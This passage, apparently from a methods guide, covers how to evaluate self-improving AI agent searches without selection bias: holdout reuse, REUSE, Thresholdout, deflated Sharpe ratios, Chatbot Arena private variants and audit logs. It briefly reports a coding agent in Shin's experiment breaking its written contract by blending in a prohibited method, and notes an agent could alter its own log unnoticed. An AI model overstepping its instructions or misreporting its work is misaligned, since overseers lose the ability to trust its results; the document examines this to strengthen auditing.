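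Shrinking needs no extra evaluations. It reduces each accepted candidate's lead over its round's average by the share estimated from the loop's own data to be luck. This almost eliminated the average bias, but only because errors in different settings cancelled out. Shrinking corrected too much on TREC, where the early gains were large and real, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K. Comparing candidates with one another cannot reveal an error they all share, and reusing the selection set builds up that kind of error.

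A 64-item audit can show that a claimed gain of 20 points is false, but it cannot distinguish a three-point gain from no gain. The average true gain in the 16-item runs was 6.2 points, only slightly more than the audit's error of 5.7. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. For the refund agent, an audit of 64 scenarios in families of ten would have a standard error of about 7.7 points, so the developer has good reason to use all 200.

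### Choosing among several finalists

A search may end with several versions whose selection scores are too close to tell them apart. If the refund developer runs four equally good finalists on the holdout and reports the best score, that score will be about 3.2 points too high on average, under the same assumptions as before. The simplest remedy is to pick one finalist before opening the holdout, using the selection scores, cost or the fraud team's judgment. The developer could also choose a finalist on ten of the holdout families and measure its gain on the other ten, but the standard error of the measured gain would rise from 4.4 to 6.2 points.

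Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN that uses all the scenarios for both purposes, though never the same scenario for both within one split. The developer first freezes the shortlist, so that no new candidate can join it. SIREN then divides a separate pool of scenarios at random into a scoring half and a measuring half. It converts each finalist's score s on the scoring half into a weight,

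weight = exp(s/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ),

where the sum runs over all finalists and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the leader. These weights determine how much each finalist's score on the measuring half counts towards an average. SIREN repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results.

SIREN estimates uncertainty with a bootstrap, a method that reweights the data at random to estimate how much a result would vary. It calculates how much each scenario contributed to the estimate, both directly through the measured scores and indirectly through the weights. It then multiplies these contributions by random numbers and adds them up, doing this 2,000 times without repeating the search. The spread of the totals gives a confidence interval.

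Xu and colleagues tested SIREN on maths and law questions with eleven language models, two tuning methods and four budgets. They compared SIREN's estimate and the winner's score with a reference value calculated from 100,000 random splits. The winner's score was too high by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and tuning method, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. SIREN matched the reference on whether tuning beat the default prompt in 167 of 176 cases, and the winner's score matched it in 109.

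This comparison favours SIREN, because the reference applies SIREN's weighting rule to the same scores. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods' apparent error comes partly from estimating a different quantity. That difference can be large. The main experiments used τ = 1, which gives nearly equal weights when scores lie between 0 and 1. If four refund finalists scored 70%, 72%, 74% and 80%, their weights would all be between 24% and 27%, and SIREN's estimate would be about 74%, roughly the shortlist's average. A developer who intends to release the 80% version wants to know how good that version is.

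Setting τ to 0.02 would put about 93% of the weight on the leading candidate. But the theory requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores, and a very small τ comes close to picking the leader outright. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, intervals based on picking the leader contained the true value only 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for intervals based on the smoother weights.

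The guarantees also treat the shortlist as fixed, so they do not cover how good a shortlist a second search would produce. They hold only for large pools of independent scenarios. The refund developer has only 20 related families, so it would be better to choose one finalist in advance.

### Limiting what each answer reveals

A retailer that wants to improve its refund agent every month cannot easily write twenty new families each time. Reusing a holdout is safer if each result reveals little about its scenarios, and researchers have proposed several ways to limit what a result reveals.

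Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, compares a version's selection score with its holdout score. If the two are close, it returns the selection score, which the developer already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance. When the allowance runs out, the developer can no longer query the holdout. The comparison also includes noise, so the developer can't work out the exact holdout score by asking slightly different questions.

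If the threshold is five points, a developer whose refund agent scores 76% on the selection set and 74% on the holdout would usually be given 76% as the answer. If the scores were 80% and 68%, the answer would be near 68%, and the allowance would shrink. Mainly large disagreements use up the allowance, so a developer who doesn't overfit can ask many questions. The proof relies on differential privacy, a technique that adds enough noise to hide the influence of any single data point. With only 200 scenarios, each worth half a point, the guarantee would be too weak to help measure a gain of a few points.

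Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, also in 2015, for the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. It releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and it rounds that score. Otherwise it repeats the old best. If the best refund agent so far has 74% and the margin is two points, a version that scores 75% and one that scores 60% both get 74% back. A proposer who tries small edits and combines those that raised the score slightly would learn nothing from most of the edits.

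Bertran and colleagues reduce the answer to a single bit, which tells the explorer only whether the new model beat the running best. Their theory counts the possible sequences of answers. Suppose the explorer may ask T questions. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. By the j-th improvement, the earlier ones can have fallen in at most

N = (T − 1 choose j − 1)

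different patterns. As with the short prompts, if δ is the chance of error allowed for that improvement, the model's score on n test items differs from its true score by no more than

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

In their example, the explorer asks up to 50 questions about 5,000 items and stops after seven improvements, with a total error of 5% divided equally among the seven. The same formula shows what happens with 200 scenarios:

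| Improvement | Possible patterns | Bound, 5,000 items (points) | Bound, 200 scenarios (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Third | 1,176 | 3.6 | 17.8 |
| Seventh | About 14 million | 4.7 | 23.5 |

With 5,000 items, reuse adds little to the error bound, since 14 million patterns only double it. The size of the holdout matters much more. Even if the refund developer uses the whole 5% on a single look at 200 scenarios, the bound is 9.6 points. It is wide partly because it must hold for any pass rate. Bertran and colleagues use a version that can be about half as wide when accuracy is far from 50%.

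In their experiments on eight datasets, explorers with one-bit feedback did at least as well as explorers with full scores, so hiding the scores did not obviously slow the search. But these explorers worked with at least 5,000 validation items, so one-bit feedback on a few hundred agent scenarios might be much less useful.

### How REUSE works

The one-bit bound limits the error in a version's score. REUSE, a method Sun and colleagues published in September 2026, limits the risk of false promotions, which are accepted changes that aren't real improvements. It lets a search test candidates repeatedly on one fixed evaluation set while keeping the chance of even one false promotion below a chosen level, such as 5%.

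The guarantee depends on two assumptions. First, the evaluation set must be a random sample of the real tasks, drawn independently of the development data, the starting system and the proposer's random choices. Second, the search must receive no information about the evaluation set except the decisions to accept or reject, which rules out scores, transcripts and lists of failed tasks. The proposer may otherwise use any model and study the development data without limit.

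Each round then has five steps:

1. The proposer writes one or more candidates, using the development data and the earlier decisions.
2. REUSE runs each candidate and the incumbent on the evaluation set and counts wins and losses.
3. It applies McNemar's test to these counts, using part of an error allowance set for that point in the search.
4. If any candidates pass, it promotes the one with the largest measured gain. The proposer learns only which candidate replaced the incumbent, or that none did.
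5. For a promoted candidate, it uses the rest of the allowance to calculate a lower limit on the true gain. It adds this limit to a running total, which also stays hidden from the proposer.

This works because, once the development data and random choices are fixed, the proposer's next candidate depends only on the accept and reject decisions so far. It would write one candidate after "accept, reject", for example, and another after "reject, reject". The whole tree of possible candidates could therefore be drawn before anyone sees the evaluation set, so an ordinary test is valid for each of them. The actual search follows only one branch. If the error allowances for the entire tree add up to no more than 5%, they also cover that branch, however the proposer adapts.

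The allowance for each candidate is

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × (t − 1 choose p) × K^(p + 1)],

where α is the total error, t the round, p the number of promotions so far and K the number of candidates per round. The term (t − 1 choose p) counts the ways in which p promotions could fall among the earlier rounds, and the powers of K allow for which candidate won each time.

Suppose the refund developer sets α at 5%, tests one candidate a round and gives half of each allowance to the test. In round 1, the allowance is 0.05/(2 × 2), or 1.25%, so the test gets 0.625%. The candidate needs eight straight wins, which have a probability of 1/256, or 0.39%, because seven have a probability of 0.78%. In round 10 after two promotions, the allowance is 0.05/(110 × 12 × 36), about one in a million, and the candidate needs 21 straight wins. PACE, which does not correct for reuse, would still require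 only eight.

Real candidates also lose some scenarios. If two versions get different results on 40 of the 200 refund holdout scenarios, the candidate needs 29 wins and 11 losses in round 1, a measured gain of nine points. In round 10, after two promotions, it needs 36 wins and 4 losses, a gain of 16 points. Few edits to an agent that already passes 70% of its scenarios will improve it that much. Reliably detecting a four-point gain at that stage would take about 3,600 scenarios, by the paper's approximation for the smallest detectable gain. These calculations treat the scenarios as independent, so families of related scenarios would make the requirement stricter.

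A less demanding formula might not solve this problem. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a class of rules that promote a candidate when its score passes a threshold, the threshold must rise at a similar rate as promotions accumulate. Otherwise, a proposer that sees only the decisions could eventually force a false promotion.

### Sun and colleagues' experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a forestry dataset, where the task was to predict from map and soil data whether a particular type of tree cover is present. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to the settings of a conventional machine learning program. The researchers ran each method with 30 seeds and counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 examples that no method had used.

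| Rule | Final gain, 2,000 items (points) | Promotions per run, 2,000 items | False promotions, 2,000 items | Final gain, 10,000 items (points) | False promotions, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
| McNemar's test, 5% per candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| McNemar's test, Bonferroni | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

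(False promotions are totals over 30 runs.)

REUSE made no false promotions, but its final models were no better than those of the greedy rule. The greedy rule's mistakes were small. With 2,000 items, its worst promotion lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, and later changes made up the loss. This fits Hu and Tang's finding that stricter rules keep out bad changes without improving the final result. REUSE's main advantage is a log in which every accepted change is probably a real improvement.

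REUSE's strong final gain also owed much to screening, which the other methods lacked. It first tried changes on 20,000 development examples and submitted a candidate to the evaluation set only when the development scores showed a convincing gain. In a separate set of ten runs, it used the evaluation set only about four times per run. The allowance shrinks only when REUSE uses the evaluation set, so screening kept the tests from becoming too strict. A variant that tested one candidate in every round also made no false promotions, but it accepted only 1.0 change per run with 2,000 items and 3.3 with 10,000. The refund developer has 100 development scenarios, which would provide a much less reliable screen.

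The test still mattered when the screen was weak. In ten runs with only 500 development examples and a looser screen, REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that brought no real gain. When the researchers switched the test off and accepted every submission, they made six false promotions. Final performance was again about the same.

The running total of lower limits was correct but very cautious. With 2,000 items, it guaranteed an average gain of 0.92 points when the actual gain was about seven. Comparing the final system directly with the starting one, under a separate 5% error allowance, raised the guaranteed gain to 3.10 points. The direct comparison needs only one margin of error for the whole search, not one for every promotion. With 10,000 items, it guaranteed 5.33 points.

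All of this evidence comes from one task, classifying rows in a table, with thousands of test items and a limited set of possible changes. Sun and colleagues name coding agents and model training as the next settings to try. An agent's suite is usually much smaller and its results vary more between runs, so the developer of a refund agent could keep the guarantee but might never see a change promoted.

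### The leak from monitoring

Developers sometimes plot the holdout score after every round to monitor the search. Even if the acceptance rule ignores this score, it can influence the developer's decisions about when to stop, which run to restart and which version to release. If the refund search produced 20 equally good versions and the developer released the one with the highest holdout score, its holdout gain would be about 5.8 points too high on average, assuming half of the error variance is specific to each version.

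Monitoring the search with the holdout leaks less information if the holdout can only trigger a single alarm that ends the search. If the alarm can come in any of 20 rounds, there are 20 possible outcomes instead of one, and the counting formula raises the bound for 200 scenarios from 9.6 to 12.9 points. The developer can avoid even this increase by monitoring the search with a separate set of scenarios, as the rule for detecting over-optimisation already requires.

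If the developer wants a curve of held-out progress for the final report, the custodian of the holdout can score each accepted version and keep the results sealed until the search ends. Bertran and colleagues similarly used their holdout data only for evaluation after the fact. Sealed scores can't influence the search, but picking the best point on the curve afterwards would reintroduce the same bias. The plan should therefore specify which version's score will be the final result, such as the last accepted one.

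### When to replace the holdout

A holdout needs replacing as soon as the proposer, or anyone who guides it, has read its scenarios or transcripts. It also needs replacing once the developer has used all the openings the plan allowed, or when the required gain has grown larger than the next edits could plausibly achieve. A holdout can become less useful even without a leak. If the agent already passes 97% of it, no future version can gain more than three percentage points, and if fraudsters adopt new tricks, a good score on the old ones matters less.

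The old scenarios are still useful in the development set. They add twenty families that the proposer has never studied, and their transcripts may explain why an earlier gain failed to carry over.

The new holdout should consist of new scenario families written by people who have not seen how the agent performs. Someone must also check it for overlap with the scenarios already in use. After their experiments, Hu and Tang found that 12 questions in one held-out set also appeared word for word in the pool that supplied their selection items and failure examples. Their conclusions held when they removed the duplicates, which affected at most two of the 600 held-out items in any run. But in a holdout of 200 scenarios, a single duplicated template could affect ten.

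Replacing only a few families at a time takes less work, but five new families of ten scenarios would measure a gain with a standard error of about 8.7 points, which is too imprecise to show whether the older families have become misleading. Sun and colleagues also leave periodically refreshed sets to future work, so REUSE's guarantee does not yet cover a mixture of old and new scenarios. With a completely new and independent set, the error allowance resets, and the next candidate needs eight straight wins instead of 21. The 5% then applies to each set separately, so the chance of a false promotion still grows over a series of holdouts.

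Scores on the old and new holdouts are not directly comparable, because one may be harder. The developer should run the current version on both when switching. If it scores 74% on the old holdout and 69% on the new one, a later version that scores 72% on the new holdout has a measured gain of three points, even though 72% is lower than the earlier 74%.

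## Recording the search so that others can judge it

The retailer's managers, or the reviewers of a published study, see two scores and a description of how the refund developer got them. They have no direct way of knowing that the developer opened the holdout only once or stopped the search at 20 candidates, but they can check the description against the search record.

### What the record contains

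| Item | Contents | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Dated plan | The three sets, the acceptance and stopping rules, and which version's score will count | Whether the developer chose the rules before seeing results |
| Versions | Exact copies of the agent, proposer and scoring script, with model names and run dates | Whether the scores came from the same test |
| Search space and budget | What the proposer could change, and how many tries it had | How much luck could have added to the score |
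| Candidates | Every one, including failed, stopped and abandoned ones | Whether the count is right, and how the typical candidate did |
| Results | Pass or fail for each scenario and seed | The gain, its standard error and any family that got worse |
| Decisions | The figures behind each acceptance or rejection | Whether the developer followed the acceptance rule |
| Holdout log | Date, version, person and result for each use | Whether the holdout had already steered the search |
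| Departures | Each change to the plan, when it happened and which results the developer had seen | Whether the change could have favoured one answer |

Total scores don't show how many scenarios the final version fails that the earlier version passed. A nine-point gain on 100 scenarios has a standard error of 2.9 points if the final version newly passes nine scenarios and newly fails none, but 6.9 points if it newly passes 29 and newly fails 20. Readers need the results for each scenario to tell these cases apart. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of self-improvement claims, releases both its per-sample records and the code that calculates every reported number from them. A coding assistant helped run the experiments, but no language model produced or copied any of the figures.

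The log should include abandoned candidates, because they may have been dropped over a poor partial score. It should give version numbers for both the agent and the scoring script, since scores from before and after a repair to the script come from different tests. It should also include run dates, because a hosted model can change while keeping its name. Downloaded models can change too. Hu and Tang released their code and run records, but they note that they did not fix the exact revisions of the models they downloaded, so someone repeating the study could get slightly different ones.

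### An auditable agent loop

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes a search that produces most of this record as it runs. The search adapts Andrej Karpathy's open-source program autoresearch and needs only four files. A written contract sets out the goal, the rules and the budget. The agent may edit one script, which contains the method under development. A second script, which the agent may not edit, scores the first on fixed data. The fourth file is the log.

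In each round the agent edits its script, saves a snapshot in git and runs the scoring script. It then adds a row to the log with the snapshot's identifier, the score, a one-line description and a status of "keep", "discard" or "crash". It writes this row before keeping the new script or returning to the best one so far, so an interruption at that point cannot erase the record of a rejected attempt. When a new session starts, the agent compares the last row with the last snapshot and scores any snapshot that has no row.

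Shin tried this on a forecasting problem. Economists often combine forecasts by taking their simple average, which is hard to beat. In 2019, Diebold and Shin proposed a method that drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the others towards equality, but left open how to choose its two settings in real time. Shin asked Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.6, to find a rule for choosing these settings, using 23 forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area. The scoring script measured the typical forecast error over 65 quarters, from late 2000 to the end of 2016, and gave the agent's script only data from before each forecast.

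Three separate searches each had a budget of about 200 tries. Shin added the holdout data, which covers 2017 to 2025, only after all three had ended, so it was never in the agents' workspace. The table gives each method's error as a percentage of the simple average's error, so lower is better.

| Method | Tries | Search sample | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method from the 2019 study | – | 91.6 | 97.4 | 102.0 |
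| Search 1 | 232 | 85.8 | 94.5 | 86.1 |
| Search 2 | 228 | 51.0 | 81.1 | 73.9 |
| Search 3 | 201 | 80.8 | 108.9 | 116.5 |

All three searches beat the earlier methods on the search sample, and two still did on the holdout. The second search cut the error by 49% on the search sample but by only 19% on the holdout. The third did better than the first on the search sample but worse on the holdout. The holdout has only 36 quarters, so even the two successes are uncertain. In one-sided tests against the simple average, the two successful searches had p-values of 0.18 and 0.13, and Shin treats these tests as descriptive.

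Readers can also use the log to see part of why the third search failed. The contract prohibited the agent from combining the method with others, but it also included a suggestion to try "more radical approaches" if the agent ran out of ideas. The agent stayed close to its task for more than 100 tries and reduced the error from 1.504 to 1.320. By try 138 it had started blending in a second forecasting method, which helped bring the error down to 1.216 by the end. On the holdout, two earlier versions without the blend did about as well as the simple average, at 100.5% and 102.0%, while the final version reached 108.9%.

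Breaking the contract did not always make the forecasts worse. The second search stopped tuning the 2019 method and instead ranked the forecasters by their recent errors, then corrected the combined forecast for its latest error. That correction accounts for most of the search's advantage on the holdout. The result is a good forecasting method, but it does not answer the question in the contract, and a reader who saw only the final score would not know that the question had changed.

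The completeness of the audit trail depends on the agent, although Shin describes the trail as automatic and complete. Under the contract, the agent must write the log itself and keep it out of version control, so it could skip or alter a row without leaving a trace in git. Shin warns elsewhere that written instructions don't bind an agent as code does. Outsiders also can't rerun the rejected scripts, because the public archive contains the logs and the final code but not the full set of snapshots. The budget was also only approximate. A controlling script blocked new sessions after 200 rows but let a session in progress continue, which is how the first search reached 232.

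The refund developer can fix the first two problems by having the scoring program write the log and by archiving every candidate. The program can also enforce part of the plan with a file-permission rule. If the search may change only prompts and tool descriptions, the program can reject any candidate with altered control code before scoring it.

### Correcting a result for the number of trials

Investment research has a similar problem, because anyone can test hundreds of trading strategies on the same past prices and present the best. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose a correction. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above a safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return. Their correction first estimates how high the best ratio would be if N independent strategies were all worthless:

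luck threshold = spread × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))].

The spread is the standard deviation of the ratios across all the strategies tried, γ is about 0.577, and z(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For 20 strategies, the expression in square brackets is 1.90, close to the exact multiplier of 1.87 used earlier for the best of 20 candidates. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

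Φ[(observed ratio − luck threshold) / standard error],

where Φ converts the result into a probability. The standard error allows for the length of the price history, and for lopsided returns and extreme gains or losses.

Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over five years of daily returns. Its standard error is about 0.45, and the measured ratios of worthless strategies would have about the same spread by chance. The luck threshold for 20 strategies is 0.45 × 1.90, or 0.86, so the deflated ratio is Φ(0.34/0.45), or about 78%. A strategy whose true ratio equaled the luck threshold would score below 1.2 about 78% of the time. The last two columns show the same calculation for a nine-point gain on the refund agent's selection set, under the earlier assumptions of 20% disagreement and partly shared errors.

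| Number tried | Sharpe ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Refund gain expected from luck (points) | Deflated result for a 9-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.6% | 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 93% | 3.7 | 88% |
| 20 | 0.86 | 78% | 5.9 | 76% |
| 100 | 1.14 | 55% | 7.9 | 60% |

For a reader who demands 95%, the same nine points are convincing if the developer tried one candidate but not if the developer tried five. Readers therefore can't properly interpret the score unless the developer also reports the number of candidates.

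The number of candidates alone isn't enough to judge the best score. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a tutorial with code, illustrates that the threshold the best score must beat rises with the spread of the results as well as the number of trials. The formula counts independent trials, so 20 similar rewrites count as fewer than 20. A reader who has every candidate's results for each scenario can estimate both the spread and how similar the candidates are. If the failed candidates were left out, the spread and the threshold would usually look too small.

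### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The effect of unreported trials became a matter of public dispute in 2025. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 243 models and two million comparisons. They found that some companies had tested many unpublished versions of a model and released only the best. Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which submits its own models to the site, and they disclose this.

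LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that every company could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It also rejected the suggestion that private testing could raise a score by 100 points or more, because that figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

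The arithmetic supports much of this reply. LMArena mentions two scores for the same model with intervals of very roughly 20 points either side. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average, far less than 100. If the site then pools the old votes with nine times as many new ones, the excess falls to two points. A constant supply of new test items makes this correction possible, and the refund developer's 100 fixed scenarios don't provide one.

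But the excess is largest on the day of release, when the score attracts the most attention. LMArena planned to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The best of ten equally good variants gains about three-quarters as much from luck as the best of 27, so a company could test ten and keep most of the advantage.

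Readers also can't learn from fresh votes how many variants failed. The programmer Simon Willison criticised an earlier reply from the site for avoiding this point, because the hidden scores would help people understand how well a company's development was going. Singh and colleagues want every score to stay public permanently, with a limit of, for example, three variants per company at a time. LMArena's policy is to publish scores only for publicly available models. As a compromise, it could publish the number of private variants and the spread of their scores without naming them, so that readers could work out the luck threshold themselves.

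Singh and colleagues also point out that nothing guarantees that the version on the leaderboard is the one customers can use. The refund developer has the same problem if someone edits the final prompt between the holdout test and the release. Comparing the released version with a saved copy of the tested one shows whether they match.

### Reporting departures from the plan

There is little reliable evidence on how often published studies of self-improving agents leave out controls of this kind. Hu and Tang cite a 2026 preprint by Arce that audited 41 papers, and they say it found that researchers commonly omit controls needed for valid results. According to the preprint's title, most of the papers fail two or more "evaluation traps". Hu and Tang do not describe how Arce selected the papers, defined a trap or checked the scoring, so their citation is not enough to support a failure rate.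 Sampling error would also be large. If 21 of 41 randomly chosen papers failed, the 95% interval for the failure rate across the whole field would be about 36% to 66%.

Hu and Tang's list of departures from their plan is a better guide to what a developer should disclose. They last changed the plan at 15:54 and started the first run at 16:07. One amendment has 16:15 in its header, which would place it after the start, and they report this as an error instead of quietly correcting it. They finished the analysis script only after the first run had started, archived it within seconds of creating it, and then ran it on the completed runs. The script printed a summary but failed while saving its output, and they changed nothing in it afterwards except to fix that fault.

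Other entries concern the analysis. Hu and Tang used a simpler statistical test than planned for two comparisons of acceptance rules, and they give the results of both tests. The simpler test gave p-values of 6.2% and 19%, and the planned one gave 5.4% and 17%, so neither conclusion changed. They also found that their method for estimating how much candidates differ had subtracted too much noise. They kept the old estimates in the main results because the acceptance rule had used them during the experiment, and they used a corrected method in later analyses. They also record restarting one run from the beginning after a memory failure stalled it.

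The changes to the GEPA experiments were larger. Hu and Tang had planned 4,000 scoring calls per run and held-out scores for every candidate, but they reduced both to save time. They also added a measure, the gain on the validation set, after seeing the results of the first eight runs. Those runs all used 256 validation items, so Hu and Tang had not yet seen results from the smaller sets, where the largest errors later appeared. The measure they had planned leads to the same finding.

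These entries state what changed, when, why and what Hu and Tang had already seen, so a reader can judge how much each change matters. "We made minor changes to the protocol" would also be true of the study, but it wouldn't give the reader enough information to do that. The times come from Hu and Tang's own files and logs, so readers still have to trust the people who kept them.

### Two records of a nine-point gain

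In this hypothetical example, two teams tune copies of the refund agent, and each reports that its copy now passes 79% of its selection scenarios, up from 70%.

> **Record A.** We lodged the plan with the retailer's audit department on 2 March and began runs on 3 March. The search was limited to 20 candidates, which could change only prompts and tool descriptions. We accepted 3 and rejected 15; 1 crashed, and we stopped 1 because it invented reference numbers. On the selection set, there were 14 wins and 5 losses out of 100, a gain of 9 points. The audit department opened the holdout once, on 20 March. There were 24 wins and 16 losses out of 200, a gain of 4 points (95% interval −4.5 to 12.5). We departed from the plan on 9 March, when we repaired the scoring script and rescored the 13 versions tried so far. This took 1,300 extra runs and changed no earlier decision. The plan, log, results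 per scenario and all 21 versions are attached.

> Record B. The refund agent passes 79% of its stress tests, up from 70% before tuning. The team tried about 20 prompts over three weeks and kept the best. The figures leave out a few unstable runs. The team confirmed the improvement on held-out scenarios. The final prompt is attached.

A reviewer of Record A can first check that the four outcomes add up to 20 candidates and that 14 wins minus five losses gives nine points. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 3.2% for 14 wins and five losses, which would be fairly strong evidence for a single candidate chosen in advance. But luck alone would give the best of 20 candidates about 5.9 points. Subtracting that from nine leaves about three points, close to the four on the holdout. The reviewer would therefore take four points as the best estimate and note that the true gain could be zero.

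Because of the departure, the reviewer would want to know who repaired the script, whether the repaired version also graded the holdout, and whether the final agent shares any text with the candidate that invented reference numbers. The attachments should contain the answers. Record A supports only a modest claim, but the reviewer can see the claim's limits.

Record B has problems that the reviewer can't resolve. "About 20 prompts" might mean 20 prompts at five settings each, in which case luck alone would account for about 7.9 of the nine points. Leaving out unstable runs could also explain part of the gain. For instance, if five of the 100 runs crashed and were left out, 75 passes would appear as 79%. The sentence about held-out scenarios doesn't give the score, the number of scenarios or how many times the team opened the holdout. If the team looked at the holdout after each promising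 prompt, the holdout was a second selection set.

None of this proves that Record B's gain is false, and its agent might be better than Record A's. The team can't reconstruct a log it never kept, but it can still test the agent. If it saved the starting version, it can freeze that version and the final one, have someone else write enough new scenario families, and run both versions on them once. That test does not depend on how the search went. The retailer could use the result to decide whether to use the agent, but not to judge whether the team's tuning method is worth copying.

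### What a record cannot prove

A log can be accurate in every row and still omit trials, such as versions the developer tested on a private copy of the selection scenarios. Hiding trials is much harder if an external custodian keeps both the selection scenarios and the holdout, and the developer has no copy, because every score then has to come from the custodian's program. The custodian would have to run all 2,000 candidate tests instead of 400 holdout tests, which for a small team may be more work than the result justifies.

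Even a complete record of one search can mislead readers if the team ran several searches and published only the record of the best. To prevent this, someone outside the team can number every search before it starts and keep a public list of the numbers, so that readers can see how many searches the team started.

A timestamp can help show that the plan came first. The developer can calculate a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send it to an outsider before the first run. When the developer later publishes the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare. A match proves that the plan existed by that date, but not that nobody had tested anything earlier. A dishonest developer could also lodge hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the plan that suited the results, so the outsider should list every hash received.

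The same technique can protect the log. If each row includes the fingerprint of the row before it, changing or deleting one row breaks the match with every later row. The developer could still rebuild the whole chain, so the outsider needs to receive the latest fingerprint regularly, perhaps once a day.

Automatic logging mainly prevents runs from being forgotten or tidied out of the record. The scoring program should write one row when a run starts and another when it ends, and neither the agent nor the proposer should be able to edit them. An abandoned run then appears as a start without an end. The model provider's bill is a rough independent check on the log. If 2,000 candidate runs need about ten model calls each, the selection tests should account for about 20,000 calls. A bill for 100,000 calls would need explaining, although the extra calls could be legitimate runs on the development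 set.

Even a complete and truthful record does not show that the test measured the right thing, because any error in the scoring script carries into the logged scores. If the transcripts are kept, someone can find the error later and rescore every version. Shin also raises the possibility that a language model knows about the holdout period from its training data, even if the workspace contained no data from that period.

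Publishing everything would expose the holdout scenarios, which could then no longer serve as a holdout. The developer can instead publish the holdout results under anonymous scenario and family numbers, and leave the transcripts with the custodian until a new holdout replaces the old one, when they can be released. Transcripts of real customers' requests may have to stay private permanently.

### A checklist

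A spreadsheet and a folder of saved versions are enough to record the essential items below. Without those items, a reader can't tell how much of the gain could be due to luck or whether the holdout was still unused. The desirable items reduce how much the reader has to take on trust, and matter most when the developer benefits from a high score or other people will rely on the result.

| Stage | Essential | Desirable |
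|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | A dated plan with the sets, budget and rules; saved copies of the starting agent and the scoring script | The plan's fingerprint and a search number, both held by an outsider; an analysis script already tested on made-up data |
| During the search | A row for every candidate, whatever became of it; results per scenario and seed; the reason for each decision | Rows written by the scoring program; a saved copy of every rejected candidate; transcripts; model calls and hours of human work |
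| At the holdout | The date, version and result of every use; the starting and final versions run under the same conditions | A custodian who runs the test; results for each family |
| In the report | The selection gain and the holdout gain with its uncertainty; the number of candidates; every departure, with what the developer had seen by then | The spread of all candidates' scores; code that recalculates every figure; a repeat of the final comparison by someone else |
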